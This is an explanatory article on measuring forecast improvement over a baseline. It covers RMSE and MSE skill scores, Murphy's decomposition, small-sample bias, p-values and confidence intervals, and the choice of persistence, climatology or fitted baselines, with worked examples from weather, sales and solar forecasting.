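# Measuring forecast improvement over a baseline: skill scores and significance tests across many series

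## What it means for a forecast to beat a baseline

Forecast evaluation, which meteorologists call forecast verification, compares forecasts with what happened. Someone with a new method for predicting electricity demand, monthly sales or tomorrow's temperature usually wants to know whether it does better than a simpler alternative, called the baseline (also the reference or benchmark forecast). They often report the result as a single percentage, called a skill score, which might show that the new method's errors are 12% smaller than the baseline's.

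The word "skill" comes from the weather services. In a 1993 essay on forecast quality, Allan Murphy distinguished accuracy, the closeness of forecasts to outcomes, from skill, which is accuracy relative to that of a reference forecast. The distinction matters because some weather is easy to forecast, as JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a reference site by an international working group of meteorologists, points out. In the site's made-up year of daily rain forecasts, 83% are right, but forecasting "no rain" every day would be right 71% of the time because 260 of the 365 days are dry.

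According to Murphy, methods for checking forecasts received little attention before 1880. In 1884, Sergeant Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published results from an experimental programme of tornado forecasts. Murphy's *Skill Scores Based on the Mean Square Error* (1988) defined scores that compare a forecast's squared error with that of a climatological forecast, the long-run average weather. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, similarly compared economic forecasts with extrapolations of each series' own past. Business forecasters still use relative-error measures such as Theil's U, which *Forecasting Performance Evaluation and Reporting* describes as a comparison with a benchmark, typically a naive model.

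### Series, horizon and rolling origin

A time series, or series, is a sequence of observations over time, such as monthly sales of one product or daily temperature at one station. A forecast is an estimate of a later value in the series, using only what was known at an earlier point. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, call the last known data point the forecast origin and the distance from it to the point being forecast the horizon. If sales are known up to December, a forecast for March has a horizon of three months.

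A flexible method can fit past data very closely and still predict badly, so its errors on the data used to fit it are a poor guide to its accuracy. *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, from a textbook by Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos, explains that a method's accuracy can be determined only from its performance on new data. Evaluators therefore hold back the later part of each series as a test period, and the errors in that period are called out-of-sample errors.

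With a single origin, all of those errors come from one stretch of history, which may have been unusually calm or volatile. The common remedy is rolling-origin evaluation. The evaluator fixes the horizon, forecasts from one origin, then repeatedly moves the origin forward and forecasts again until the data end. Hewamalage and colleagues cite Leonard Tashman's review, *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy* (2000), for the distinction between fixed and rolling origins. They also warn that test data at one origin become training data at the next, and careless code can let future values leak into the fitting.

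The number of origins to use depends partly on how much computing they require. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, uses up to 20 origins for datasets with fewer than 10 series, up to 10 for those with 10 to 2,000 series, and one for larger datasets. *Greykite* (2022), a paper on LinkedIn's forecasting software, recommends that each test period be as long as the horizon the forecaster will face in real use. When these periods overlap, neighbouring errors partly reflect the same events, so 20 overlapping periods provide less information than 20 separate ones.

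### Root mean squared error

The evaluator now has a list of errors and needs one number. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared difference between outcome and forecast:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(y_t-\hat{y}_t\right)^2}$$

where $y_t$ is the outcome, $\hat{y}_t$ the forecast and $n$ the number of forecasts. Take a product that sold 100 units in December. At the end of each month a new method forecasts the next month's sales, and a baseline simply repeats the sales of the month just ended.

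| Month | Sales | Method's forecast | Error | Squared | Baseline's forecast | Error | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 107 | 102 | 5 | 25 | 100 | 7 | 49 |
| February | 102 | 106 | −4 | 16 | 107 | −5 | 25 |
| March | 107 | 101 | 6 | 36 | 102 | 5 | 25 |
| April | 106 | 108 | −2 | 4 | 107 | −1 | 1 |

The method's squared errors add up to 81. Their mean is 20.25, so the method's RMSE is the square root of 20.25, or 4.5 units. The baseline's squared errors add up to 100, which gives an RMSE of 5 units.

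Squaring gives large misses extra weight. JWGFVR uses an example of ten temperature forecasts with an RMSE of 3.2 °C. A single 6 °C miss accounts for 36 of the 100 squared degrees in the sum.

An error of 3.2 °C can't be judged good or bad from the number alone. The observed temperatures in that example range from −1 to 24 °C, so the weather was changeable. If the ten days are consecutive, repeating the previous day's temperature would have given an RMSE of about 5.3 °C over the last nine days, and the actual forecasts did clearly better, with an RMSE of 2.7 °C. The same RMSE of 2.7 °C would be very poor at a tropical station where the temperature barely changes from one day to the next.

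Comparing RMSE across series is worse still, because RMSE is in the units of the series. The product above has an RMSE of 4.5. If another product sells a hundred times as much and has an RMSE of 450, the average of the two is about 227, and halving the error on the lower-selling product reduces that average by only half a percent. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, warn that series with large numbers might dominate comparisons. They also cite a survey of 145 forecasting experts from the early 1980s, in which practitioners chose RMSE more often than any other measure for generalising about methods.

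### The baseline and the skill score

Dividing by the error of a baseline on the same cases removes the units. The simplest baseline is the one in the table, the naive or persistence forecast:

$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = y_t$$

Whatever the horizon $h$, the forecast is the last value known at the origin. There are other candidates, among them the climatological average that Murphy discussed alongside persistence in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* (1992), and the choice can change the result a good deal. The skill score is then

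$$\text{Skill} = 1-\frac{\text{RMSE}_{\text{method}}}{\text{RMSE}_{\text{baseline}}}$$

The fraction is the error ratio. For the product above it is 4.5/5 = 0.9, so the skill score is 0.1, or 10%. A score of 0 means that the method only matches the baseline, and a negative score means that it does worse. The maximum is 1, for a perfect forecast. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* describes the score as the gain in accuracy as a share of the gain that a perfect forecast would bring, an interpretation it credits to Murphy and Daan (1985). The method in the example achieves a tenth of the possible gain over the baseline.

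Current work on machine-learning models uses the same scale. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), for instance, scores models against the last-value baseline, but with error measures other than RMSE. Many authors use squared or absolute errors in the formula, which gives a different percentage for the same forecasts.

### Null hypothesis, p-value and confidence interval

The 10% improvement in the example rests on four months, and the method did better than the baseline in only two of them. Without January, the baseline does better, with an RMSE of 4.1 against the method's 4.3. An RMSE from a finite test period is only an estimate of the long-run expected error, and *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025), which applies its methods to time series, treats it as an estimate that needs a confidence interval.

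On a random walk, a method can beat the naive forecast only by chance, as Hewamalage and colleagues note. Each value in a random walk equals the previous one plus an unpredictable step that averages zero, so the naive forecast, which repeats the last value, is the best possible. Stock prices and wind speeds are close to random walks.

Statisticians handle the problem by starting from a null hypothesis of "no difference", which the data may or may not contradict. For two forecasts, the usual null hypothesis is equal predictive accuracy. The loss differential at each time point is the baseline's squared error minus the method's. In the table, the loss differentials are 24, 9, −11 and −3, with a mean of 4.75. Under the null hypothesis, the expected loss differential is zero, and the mean of 4.75 is due to chance in which months were in the test.

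The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as far from "no difference" as the one observed. Suppose the method has the smaller error in 15 months out of 20. If each month were an independent fair coin toss between the two forecasts, a split of 15 to 5 or more lopsided, in either direction, would have a probability of 0.041, which is the p-value. By convention, an evaluator rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is below the chosen significance level, so this result leads to rejection at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. Counting wins ignores the size of the errors and assumes that the months are independent. The Diebold–Mariano test, the standard test for comparing forecasts, uses the loss differentials themselves and allows for dependence between neighbouring time points.

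A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the forecasts are equally good, so a value of 0.041 does not mean there is a 4.1% chance that they are. A small p-value can also accompany a small improvement, because with enough data even a slightly better method will produce a tiny p-value.

A confidence interval is a range around the estimate that shows how large the improvement might plausibly be. The procedure used to calculate it would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. The interval's width depends on the standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. If a skill score of 10% has a standard error of 4 percentage points, the approximate 95% interval is 10 ± 1.96 × 4, or from 2.2% to 17.8%. This interval excludes zero, so a test at the 5% level would reject equal accuracy. With a standard error of 6 points, the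 interval runs from −1.8% to 21.8%. The evaluator then cannot rule out either no improvement or an improvement of 20%, so it would be wrong to report that the two forecasts are equally good.

In *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026) argue for intervals for these reasons and note that forecasters usually publish p-values instead. As an example, they compare two models of the US economy, one with coefficients that change over time and one with fixed coefficients. The flexible model has a skill score of 15% at the shortest horizon. Intervals that treat the forecasts as independent are narrow, but allowing for dependence over time roughly doubles their width.

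### Three questions behind one percentage

"12% better than the baseline" can be an answer to any of three questions: how large the improvement is, whether it could be due to chance on a given series, or whether it holds across series. Readers easily take it as an answer to all three.

The percentage most directly measures the size of the improvement. Whether an improvement of that size is worth having depends on how the forecast will be used, and a significance test cannot settle it. Pohle and colleagues suggest that a skill score of 10% over a simple benchmark might persuade someone to adopt a new method, while 1% might not justify the effort. For an electricity grid, even 1% could be worth a lot of money.

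Whether chance could explain the gain depends on the length of the test period and on how erratic the loss differentials are, and the percentage gain reflects neither. Each series also needs its own test, so false positives accumulate. An evaluator who runs 1,000 tests at the 5% level on series where the method has no real advantage should expect about 50 rejections.

An average skill score doesn't show how many series improved. An average of 12% over 100 series may mean that every series improved by 12%, or that 15 improved by 80% and the other 85 not at all. A company that forecasts sales of all 100 products would want to know which.

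Shchur and colleagues criticize most benchmark studies for giving only single-number summaries, and they publish two numbers for each model. One is a skill score, which measures the model's average improvement over a seasonal version of the naive forecast, using an error measure for probabilistic forecasts. The other is the average win rate, the share of comparisons with other models, across all tasks, in which the model has the lower error. The leading model, Chronos-2, has a skill score of 47.3% and a win rate of 91.4%. Further down the table, the two measures rank some models differently. CatBoost, a machine-learning method that builds many small decision trees, has a higher skill score than a combination of classical statistical models (23.0% against 20.7%) but a lower win rate (34.4% against 45.5%).

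They also calculate confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing 100 tasks at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the scores each time. The intervals don't clearly separate TiRex, in second place at 42.6%, from TimesFM-2.5, in third at 42.2%; either could come out ahead with a different mix of tasks. Because the procedure resamples whole tasks and not the time points within them, it addresses the third question, breadth, but doesn't show whether the gain on any one series is more than luck.

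## Calculating a skill score from RMSE

The formula for skill given above, 1 minus the error ratio, is a special case of a general one that works for many measures of accuracy:

$$\text{Skill}=\frac{A_{\text{method}}-A_{\text{baseline}}}{A_{\text{perfect}}-A_{\text{baseline}}}$$

$A$ is the value of the chosen measure. The numerator is the method's improvement over the baseline, and the denominator is the improvement a perfect forecast would make. In JWGFVR's year of daily rain forecasts, 304 of the 365 were right, while a constant forecast of "no rain" would have been right 260 times. The skill score is therefore (304 − 260)/(365 − 260), or 42%.

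With RMSE, lower is better and a perfect forecast scores 0:

$$S=\frac{\text{RMSE}_{\text{method}}-\text{RMSE}_{\text{baseline}}}{0-\text{RMSE}_{\text{baseline}}}=1-\frac{\text{RMSE}_{\text{method}}}{\text{RMSE}_{\text{baseline}}}$$

If the method improves on the baseline, the numerator and the denominator are both negative and the signs cancel.

Pohle and colleagues point out that a ratio of scores measures relative accuracy only if the score has a meaningful zero. Temperature in Celsius lacks one, so 20 °C is not twice as warm as 10 °C. RMSE has one because an RMSE of 0 means every forecast was exactly right. The logarithmic score, a popular measure for forecasts of a full probability distribution, has no finite best value when the outcome is continuous, so a skill score calculated from it is meaningless.

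### RMSE skill and MSE skill

Many evaluators leave out the square root and compare mean squared errors (MSE). The ratio of the MSEs is the square of the ratio of the RMSEs, so

$$S_{\text{MSE}}=1-\frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{method}}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{baseline}}}=1-(1-S)^2$$

and, in the other direction, $S=1-\sqrt{1-S_{\text{MSE}}}$. In the monthly sales example, the MSEs are 20.25 and 25, which gives a skill score of 19% for the same forecasts that scored 10% on RMSE.

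| Error ratio (RMSE) | RMSE skill | MSE skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −50% | −125% |
| 1.1 | −10% | −21% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 19% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 99% |

When an improvement is small, the skill score calculated from MSE is nearly double the one calculated from RMSE. For RMSE skill between 0 and 100%, the gap is widest at 50%, where the MSE skill is 25 percentage points higher.

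Both versions are valid and rank methods in the same order on a given series, but percentages from different papers may not be comparable because the papers may use different versions. *Potential root mean square error skill score* (Mayer and Yang, 2024) reports that meteorologists have used the MSE version for decades, while the RMSE version prevails in solar forecasting and is popular for wind power. For seasonal forecasts, the World Meteorological Organization requires the MSE version in its *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)*, which also gives the conversion to RMSE.

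A skill score's name does little to show whether it is calculated from RMSE or MSE. The *forecast_skill* function in Solar Forecast Arbiter, a software package for evaluating solar forecasts, calculates the RMSE version. JWGFVR calls the MSE version the "reduction of variance", which is the same as R² if the baseline is the mean of the outcomes in the test period.

Mayer and Yang's best solar power forecasts had an RMSE skill of 36%. A meteorologist could have reported 59% for the same forecasts and baseline by calculating skill from MSE instead.

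A paper that doesn't say whether its skill score uses MSE or RMSE can therefore make a worse method look better. Suppose two papers test different methods on the same data with the same baseline, and one reports a skill score of 30% and the other 20%. If the first used MSE and the second RMSE, the first method reduced RMSE by only 16%, so the second method is better. Readers can tell which method is better if the papers give the RMSEs, or at least the formula.

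Skill scores within a single paper can also be on different scales. Pohle and colleagues' economic model with time-varying coefficients had a skill score of about 1.8% for forecasts of the mean and about 6.2% for forecasts of the full probability distribution, averaged over variables and horizons. The first uses squared errors and corresponds to an RMSE reduction of only 0.9%. The second uses a score in the variable's units, so it should be compared with the 0.9% reduction rather than with 1.8%.

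### Murphy's decomposition

One reason to calculate the MSE version anyway is that it splits into parts that help explain where a forecast goes wrong. Murphy derived the split in his 1988 paper for a baseline that always forecasts the mean of the outcomes in the test period:

$$S_{\text{MSE}}=r^2-\left(r-\frac{s_f}{s_o}\right)^2-\left(\frac{\bar f-\bar o}{s_o}\right)^2$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, $s_f$ and $s_o$ are their standard deviations, and $\bar f$ and $\bar o$ are their means. climpred, a software package for evaluating climate predictions, includes this decomposition as a standard metric.

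The first term measures the strength of the linear relationship between forecasts and outcomes. The second penalizes conditional bias, which arises when forecasts vary too much or too little around their mean. The third penalizes overall bias, which arises when forecasts are too high or too low on average.

JWGFVR's ten temperature forecasts, which had an RMSE of 3.2 °C, can serve as an example. The forecasts average 15.0 °C and the outcomes 14.2 °C. Their standard deviations are 5.50 and 7.12 °C respectively, and their correlation is 0.914.

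| Term | Calculation | Contribution to MSE skill |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.914² | +0.836 |
| Conditional bias | (0.914 − 5.50/7.12)² | −0.020 |
| Overall bias | (0.8/7.12)² | −0.013 |
| Total | | 0.803 |

The ten forecasts have an MSE skill of 80% and an RMSE skill of 56%. They were 0.8 °C too warm on average, and their departures from average were too small. When the forecast was 1 °C above its average, the outcome was typically about 1.2 °C above its own. Correcting both biases would raise the RMSE skill only from 56% to just under 60%. That is a best case, because the correction uses the outcomes of the same ten days, whereas a forecaster would have had to estimate it from earlier days.

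Before Murphy, the economists Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969) made a similar split, dividing the MSE itself into a mean component, a slope component and a residual. For the ten temperatures, these are 0.64, 1.04 and 8.32 squared degrees, which sum to the MSE of 10. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) matches the first two components to overall and conditional bias and develops statistical inference for decompositions of this kind. Such inference matters with only ten forecasts, because a bias of 0.8 °C could easily be due to chance.

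The decomposition also shows why highly variable forecasts can score badly. Take a method with no overall bias whose forecasts vary exactly as much as the outcomes. Its MSE skill simplifies to $r^2-(r-1)^2$, or $2r-1$, which is positive only if the correlation is above 0.5. WMO gives the same threshold as an approximate rule. At a correlation of exactly 0.5, the method is no better than always forecasting the mean. If the forecaster then halves each forecast's distance from the mean, the conditional bias disappears and the MSE skill rises to 25%, or 13% on RMSE. The score improves without any new information about the weather, because less extreme forecasts have lower squared error when the information behind them is weak.

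Forecasters who aim to minimise the mean absolute error rather than the RMSE produce forecasts with a different spread, and an RMSE skill score puts them at a disadvantage. Mayer and Yang measured the effect on 32,400 sets of day-ahead solar power forecasts, each covering a full year in 15-minute steps. The set with the lowest RMSE had a skill score of 36.1%, and the set with the lowest mean absolute error scored 33.7%. This gap of 2.4 percentage points is not trivial, since the worst set scored 27.3%.

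To remove it, they propose a "potential" RMSE skill score, the score a set of forecasts would have after the best linear correction:

$$S_{\text{potential}}=1-\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho^2}{1-\gamma^2}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, and $\gamma$ is the correlation between outcomes and those one horizon earlier. The baseline is the weighted average of persistence and climatology with the lowest MSE. On this measure the two sets score 36.4% and 36.1%, so nearly all of the gap came from calibration. But a badly biased forecast can also get a high potential score, as Mayer and Yang acknowledge, so a user who receives the forecasts uncorrected needs the actual score.

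Murphy's three terms add up exactly only when the baseline is the mean of the test period, which is not known in advance. WMO asks forecasting centres to exclude each year's data when calculating the climatological forecast for that year, which adds a small correction to the formula. Applying the same rule to the ten days raises the MSE skill from 80% to 84%, because the baseline no longer includes the outcome it is forecasting. *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification* (Murphy and Epstein, 1989) decomposes the score for a baseline taken from historical climatology, adding a term for the difference between the historical mean and the mean of the test period.

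### Why gains and losses are not symmetric

A skill score can't exceed 100%, but it has no lower limit. If the method's RMSE is half the baseline's, the score is 50%. If the same two forecasts are swapped, so that the better one is the baseline, the RMSE ratio is 2 and the score is −100%. If the method's RMSE is ten times the baseline's, the score is −900%.

This matters when there is more than one score. If a method halves the RMSE on one series and doubles it on another, the two results cancel in relative terms, but the skill scores are 50% and −100%, which average −25%. Very negative scores are most likely on series that the baseline forecasts almost perfectly. If the baseline's RMSE is 0.1 units and the method's is 0.5, the score is −400%, although both errors may be too small to matter.

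The natural logarithm of the error ratio treats the two directions alike:

$$\ln\frac{\text{RMSE}_{\text{method}}}{\text{RMSE}_{\text{baseline}}}=\ln \text{RMSE}_{\text{method}}-\ln \text{RMSE}_{\text{baseline}}$$

Halving the error gives a log ratio of −0.69, and doubling it gives +0.69. Swapping the method and the baseline changes only the sign. The choice between RMSE and MSE also matters much less, because the log of the MSE ratio is always twice the log of the RMSE ratio. For small changes, the log ratio is close to the skill score with the sign reversed. For example, a 10% improvement has a log ratio of −0.105.

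The logarithm is undefined if either RMSE is zero, which can happen with a product that sold nothing throughout the test period. If only the baseline's RMSE is zero, the skill score is undefined too. If both are zero, Solar Forecast Arbiter's function returns a skill score of 0, which is a reasonable convention.

### Bias in short test periods

Because of this asymmetry, a method that is as good as the baseline in the long run does not have an average skill score of zero in short tests. The baseline will be lucky in some tests and unlucky in others. Suppose the method's MSE is 1 and the baseline's is either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. Both have an average MSE of 1, but the ratio of the method's MSE to the baseline's is either 2 or 0.67. That ratio averages 1.33, so the average skill score is −33%.

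Edward Wheatcroft's *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* works out the size of this bias for a simple case. The errors of both forecasts are independent draws from the same normal distribution with mean zero. The ratio of the two MSEs over $N$ forecasts then follows an F distribution with $N$ and $N$ degrees of freedom, whose mean is $N/(N-2)$ for $N$ above 2. The expected skill score is therefore

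$$E[S_{\text{MSE}}]=1-\frac{N}{N-2}=-\frac{2}{N-2}$$

With RMSE, the expectation involves the square root of the same ratio and the bias is much smaller, at roughly $-1/(2N-2)$.

| Number of forecasts | Expected MSE skill | Expected RMSE skill |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −100% | −17.8% |
| 12 | −20% | −4.6% |
| 24 | −9.1% | −2.2% |
| 52 | −4.0% | −1.0% |
| 100 | −2.0% | −0.5% |

With a year of monthly forecasts, a new method is therefore at a disadvantage of 20 percentage points on MSE. The log ratio is not biased in this case because its distribution is symmetric around zero.

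The bias matters little on a single series. When two equally good methods each make 12 forecasts, 95% of RMSE skill scores fall between −81% and +45%, so chance variation far outweighs a bias of 4.6%. The median skill score is zero, and the new method comes out ahead half the time. But averaging over many series tends to cancel the chance variation while leaving the bias. The average MSE skill over 1,000 such series would be near −20%, even though the new method is just as good as the baseline.

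Real forecast errors are rarely this independent. A method and its baseline usually miss the same unexpected changes, so their errors are positively correlated, which shrinks the bias. If the errors at each time point have correlation $c$ and the other assumptions hold, the expected MSE skill is $-(1-c^2)\times 2/(N-2)$. With a correlation of 0.8 and 12 forecasts, that is −7% instead of −20%. Dependence over time increases the bias, because 12 errors that resemble their neighbours contain less information than 12 independent ones. The figures in the table are best treated as a warning about short test periods and shouldn't be used to correct a real score.

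Skill scores for probability forecasts have the same problem. Wheatcroft simulated two equally good sets of probability forecasts for a yes-or-no event and found that the skill scores were biased in small samples, while the difference between the two sets' scores was not. He warns that tests based on resampled skill scores will too often indicate that the baseline is superior, and considers it reasonable to resample the differences instead.

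### Is the percentage worth having?

Wheatcroft also objects that the perfect score in the denominator is usually unattainable. Weather forecasters start from imperfect measurements of the atmosphere, so even a flawless model could not predict the exact outcome every time. A skill score well below 100% can therefore suggest room for improvement when there isn't any.

In the sales example, suppose that unforeseeable variation in monthly sales has a standard deviation of 4 units. No method can then have an RMSE below 4 in the long run, so the highest possible skill over a baseline with an RMSE of 5 is 20%. A method that scores 10% has made half of the attainable improvement.

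Pohle and colleagues, who favour skill scores, agree that skill has a ceiling, which is the skill of the best forecast anyone could make from the available information. They note that this ceiling is usually unknown. This makes it risky to compare skill scores across series, because a score of 10% on one series may be much closer to its ceiling than a score of 30% on another.

The other objection is that converting a score to a percentage can destroy its meaning. Wheatcroft accepts that the percentage is useful for mean absolute error. If that falls from 4 to 3, forecasts are 25% closer to the outcomes on average. If the MSE falls from 4 to 3, the skill score is also 25%, but it is harder to say what has improved by a quarter. Using RMSE partly answers this objection because RMSE is in the original units. In the same example, the typical error, in the root-mean-square sense, falls from 2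 to 1.73, or by 13%.

Wheatcroft's case for raw scores over skill scores is strongest for the ignorance score, a logarithmic score for probability forecasts. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so each one-bit improvement doubles that probability. Going from 2 bits to 1 doubles it and going from 4 bits to 2 quadruples it, but the skill score is 50% in both cases. Wheatcroft concludes that forecasters are often better off with raw scores in meaningful units.

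Pohle and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They argue that an expected score, or the difference between two of them, can't be interpreted on its own, whereas a skill score directly expresses the relative improvement. Using skill scores also lets them put confidence bands around a quantity that readers understand. Despite the bias, their estimates approach the true skill score as the test period grows, but this provides little assurance when there are only 12 observations.

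The best way to report an improvement in RMSE depends largely on the reader. A stock manager learns more from being told that the typical error fell from 5 units to 4.5 than that it fell by 10%, but someone comparing series in different units needs the ratio. Publishing the RMSEs of the forecast and the baseline, the number of forecasts, and the percentage takes little effort and lets readers calculate whichever version they need.

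## Choosing the baseline

The same forecasts can have a high skill score against one baseline and a negative score against another. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin, 2026) tested large pretrained models on the daily returns of five US shares. On Apple, the best model's mean absolute error was 37% lower than that of a baseline that repeats the return from a week earlier, but about 3% higher than that of a baseline that always forecasts a return of zero.

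Past returns barely predict future ones, so using an old return as the forecast only adds noise. The two scores imply that the zero forecast would have scored about 39% against the weekly baseline, higher than the model's score.

### Persistence, climatology and their combination

Persistence is hard to beat when a series changes little over the forecast horizon or behaves like a random walk. Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, forecast the closing level of the S&P 500 share index one day ahead, over about 966 trading days. Persistence had an RMSE of 53.16 index points. Five linear models, which also used interest rates, market volatility and other indicators, had RMSEs between 54.63 and 55.19, so their skill scores ranged from −2.8% to −3.8%. Forecasts from persistence and from the linear models all had a correlation of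 0.997 with the outcomes.

Climatology, the long-run average, is hard to beat at horizons so long that the current value is of little use. Suppose a series varies around a constant mean $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$, and values $h$ steps apart have a correlation of $\rho$. The expected squared errors are then

$$\text{MSE}_{\text{climatology}}=\sigma^2,\qquad \text{MSE}_{\text{persistence}}=2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

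Persistence is therefore better only if $\rho$ is above 0.5. A weighted average of the two is at least as good as either:

$$\hat y_{t+h}=\rho\,y_t+(1-\rho)\,\mu,\qquad \text{MSE}_{\text{combination}}=\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)$$

| Correlation $\rho$ | Climatology RMSE (in units of $\sigma$) | Persistence RMSE | Combination RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
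| 0.25 | 1 | 1.22 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |

*Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) notes that the RMSE of persistence levels off at √2 times that of climatology, for the reason given in the last row. The paper counts a weather forecast as useful only if it beats both persistence and climatology.

Murphy wanted a stricter baseline, the linear combination of climatology and persistence. According to *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, evaluators generally agreed that the baseline should be the most accurate naive method. Meteorologists had known for about 30 years that the combination was more accurate than either of its parts, but few used it. Murphy expected many skill scores to fall if they did. At a correlation of 0.5, a method can beat both persistence and climatology by 13% and still be no better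 than the combination.

The choice of baseline can change a skill score considerably. *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting* (Voyant, Notton and colleagues, 2022) compared simple baselines at Ajaccio in Corsica. One hour ahead, the choice hardly mattered, because persistence had an RMSE of 22.1% of the mean radiation and the combination had 21.3%. Five hours ahead, persistence had 52.7% and the combination 33.6%. A new method with an error of 30% at that horizon would have a skill score of 43% against persistence but only 11% against the combination.

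The combination isn't always better, because the formula assumes a stable mean and correlation. In forecasts for the Greek island of Tilos, persistence had a lower error than the combination 15 minutes ahead (13.5% against 19.3%), but a much higher one 150 minutes ahead (117% against 26%).

### The Met Office and the two-winter average

Mailier (2009), in *Can We Really Trust Long-Range Weather Forecasts?*, gave an example of a simple baseline that removed apparent skill. The UK Met Office forecast the winter state of the North Atlantic Oscillation (NAO), a pressure pattern that tends to bring northern Europe mild, wet winters when its index is positive and cold, dry ones when it is negative. Its statistical model used Atlantic sea surface temperatures from the previous May. The forecasts had the right sign in 68% of 59 winters, which seems much better than a coin toss.

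Mailier's baseline used no physics. It forecast the average of the NAO index over the two preceding winters.

| Measure, 1950/51 to 2008/09 | Met Office | Two-winter average |
|---|---|---|
| Correct sign | 68% | 69% |
| Correlation with outcome | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Mean squared error | 1.07 | 0.89 |

The Met Office forecasts have an RMSE skill score of about −10% against the two-winter average. Neither set of forecasts had much overall bias, and their correlations were nearly equal. By Murphy's decomposition, the gap in MSE must therefore come mainly from conditional bias, and the Met Office forecasts were probably too extreme. Correcting this would have narrowed the gap but would not have made them more accurate than the average.

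Mailier argued that random forecasts were too weak a baseline because successive winters tend to resemble each other. Plain persistence was also unsuitable because it does not account for how much winters vary.

The difference in correct signs is only one winter, and the baseline has an unfair advantage if Mailier chose two winters after trying other lengths on the same record. *State-space modeling of intra-seasonal persistence in daily climate indices* (2018) uses a moving average whose length was chosen on the evaluated data, and notes that the resulting correlations are probably too high. Mailier's result also applies only to the statistical model of the time. Comer, Scaife and colleagues (2026) examine NAO forecasts from the Met Office's later global seasonal system in *Seasonal predictions of the Winter North Atlantic oscillation*.

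### Seasonal naive and fitted models

For monthly sales of toys, last December is a better guide to this December than November is. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same point in the previous season:

$$\hat y_{t+h}=y_{t+h-m}$$

Here $m$ is the length of the season, such as 12 for monthly data, and the horizon is no longer than one season. In *IND-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of industrial series, the last-value forecast's overall error was 22% larger than the seasonal naive forecast's. On many tasks the season length was set to one step, which made the two baselines identical.

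The seasonal naive method is easy to beat when a series has a trend. If sales grow by 20% a year, its forecasts will be about 17% too low. It is also weak when there is no seasonal pattern, as with Apple's returns.

A fitted statistical model can account for both trend and seasonality. Many such models use exponential smoothing, which gives recent observations more weight than older ones. *SynForecast* (2026) compared neural networks with simple methods in ten combinations of data frequency and length of history. AutoETS, which automatically selects a form of exponential smoothing, had the lowest error in seven combinations, and the seasonal naive method had the lowest in two.

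Even for series without trend or seasonality, a fitted model may be a better baseline than persistence. Franses (2019), in *IMA(1,1) as a new benchmark for forecast evaluation*, argues for the IMA(1,1) model, whose forecasts are equivalent to simple exponential smoothing. Knaff and Landsea (1997), in *An El Niño–Southern Oscillation Climatology and Persistence (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme*, used a regression on climatology, persistence and the recent trend. They left out any physical model of El Niño so that more sophisticated methods would have a strong "no-skill" forecast to beat.

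No single simple method is most accurate everywhere. Exponential smoothing did best for solar radiation at Nancy in north-eastern France, while an average of several simple methods did best at Ajaccio. Voyant and colleagues advise forecasters to try all the available options. Evaluators should choose the baseline using data from before the test period, because having the lowest error in the test period is partly due to chance.

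### The current system and the missing ingredient

Someone deciding whether to replace a forecasting system needs to know whether the new one is better than the one in use. In the monthly sales example, the new method had an RMSE of 4.5 and persistence had an RMSE of 5, which gave the method a 10% skill score over persistence. But if the company's current software has an RMSE of 4.4, switching to the new method would make forecasts slightly worse. The fairest record of the current system is the archive of forecasts it issued, including any manual adjustments by staff, because rerunning the software today may use revised data that nobody had at the time.

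A researcher who wants to know why a method works needs a different baseline, the same model without the new component. *How do I know if my forecasts are better?* gives an example from the European Flood Awareness System. The paper's preferred baseline runs the river model on the latest observed weather instead of a weather forecast. Since the river model is the same, any improvement over this baseline comes from the weather forecast.

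Without comparing a model to a reduced version of itself, it is easy to credit an improvement to the wrong part of the method. *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) found that overlooked design choices and implementation details explained a substantial part of the improvements reported for leading neural networks. The full model often includes the reduced one as a special case, and this nesting complicates significance tests.

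### Conditions for a fair comparison

Both forecasts must cover the same cases. EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page for meteorologists, includes this requirement in its definition of a skill score. Missing forecasts can break this rule. Suppose the method in the sales example had crashed in January. Its RMSE over the other three months is 4.3, which gives a skill score of 14% against the baseline's four-month RMSE of 5. Over the same three months, the baseline's RMSE is 4.1 and the skill score is −5%. Shchur and colleagues use the seasonal naive forecast's error for failed runs so that every model has a result on every task.

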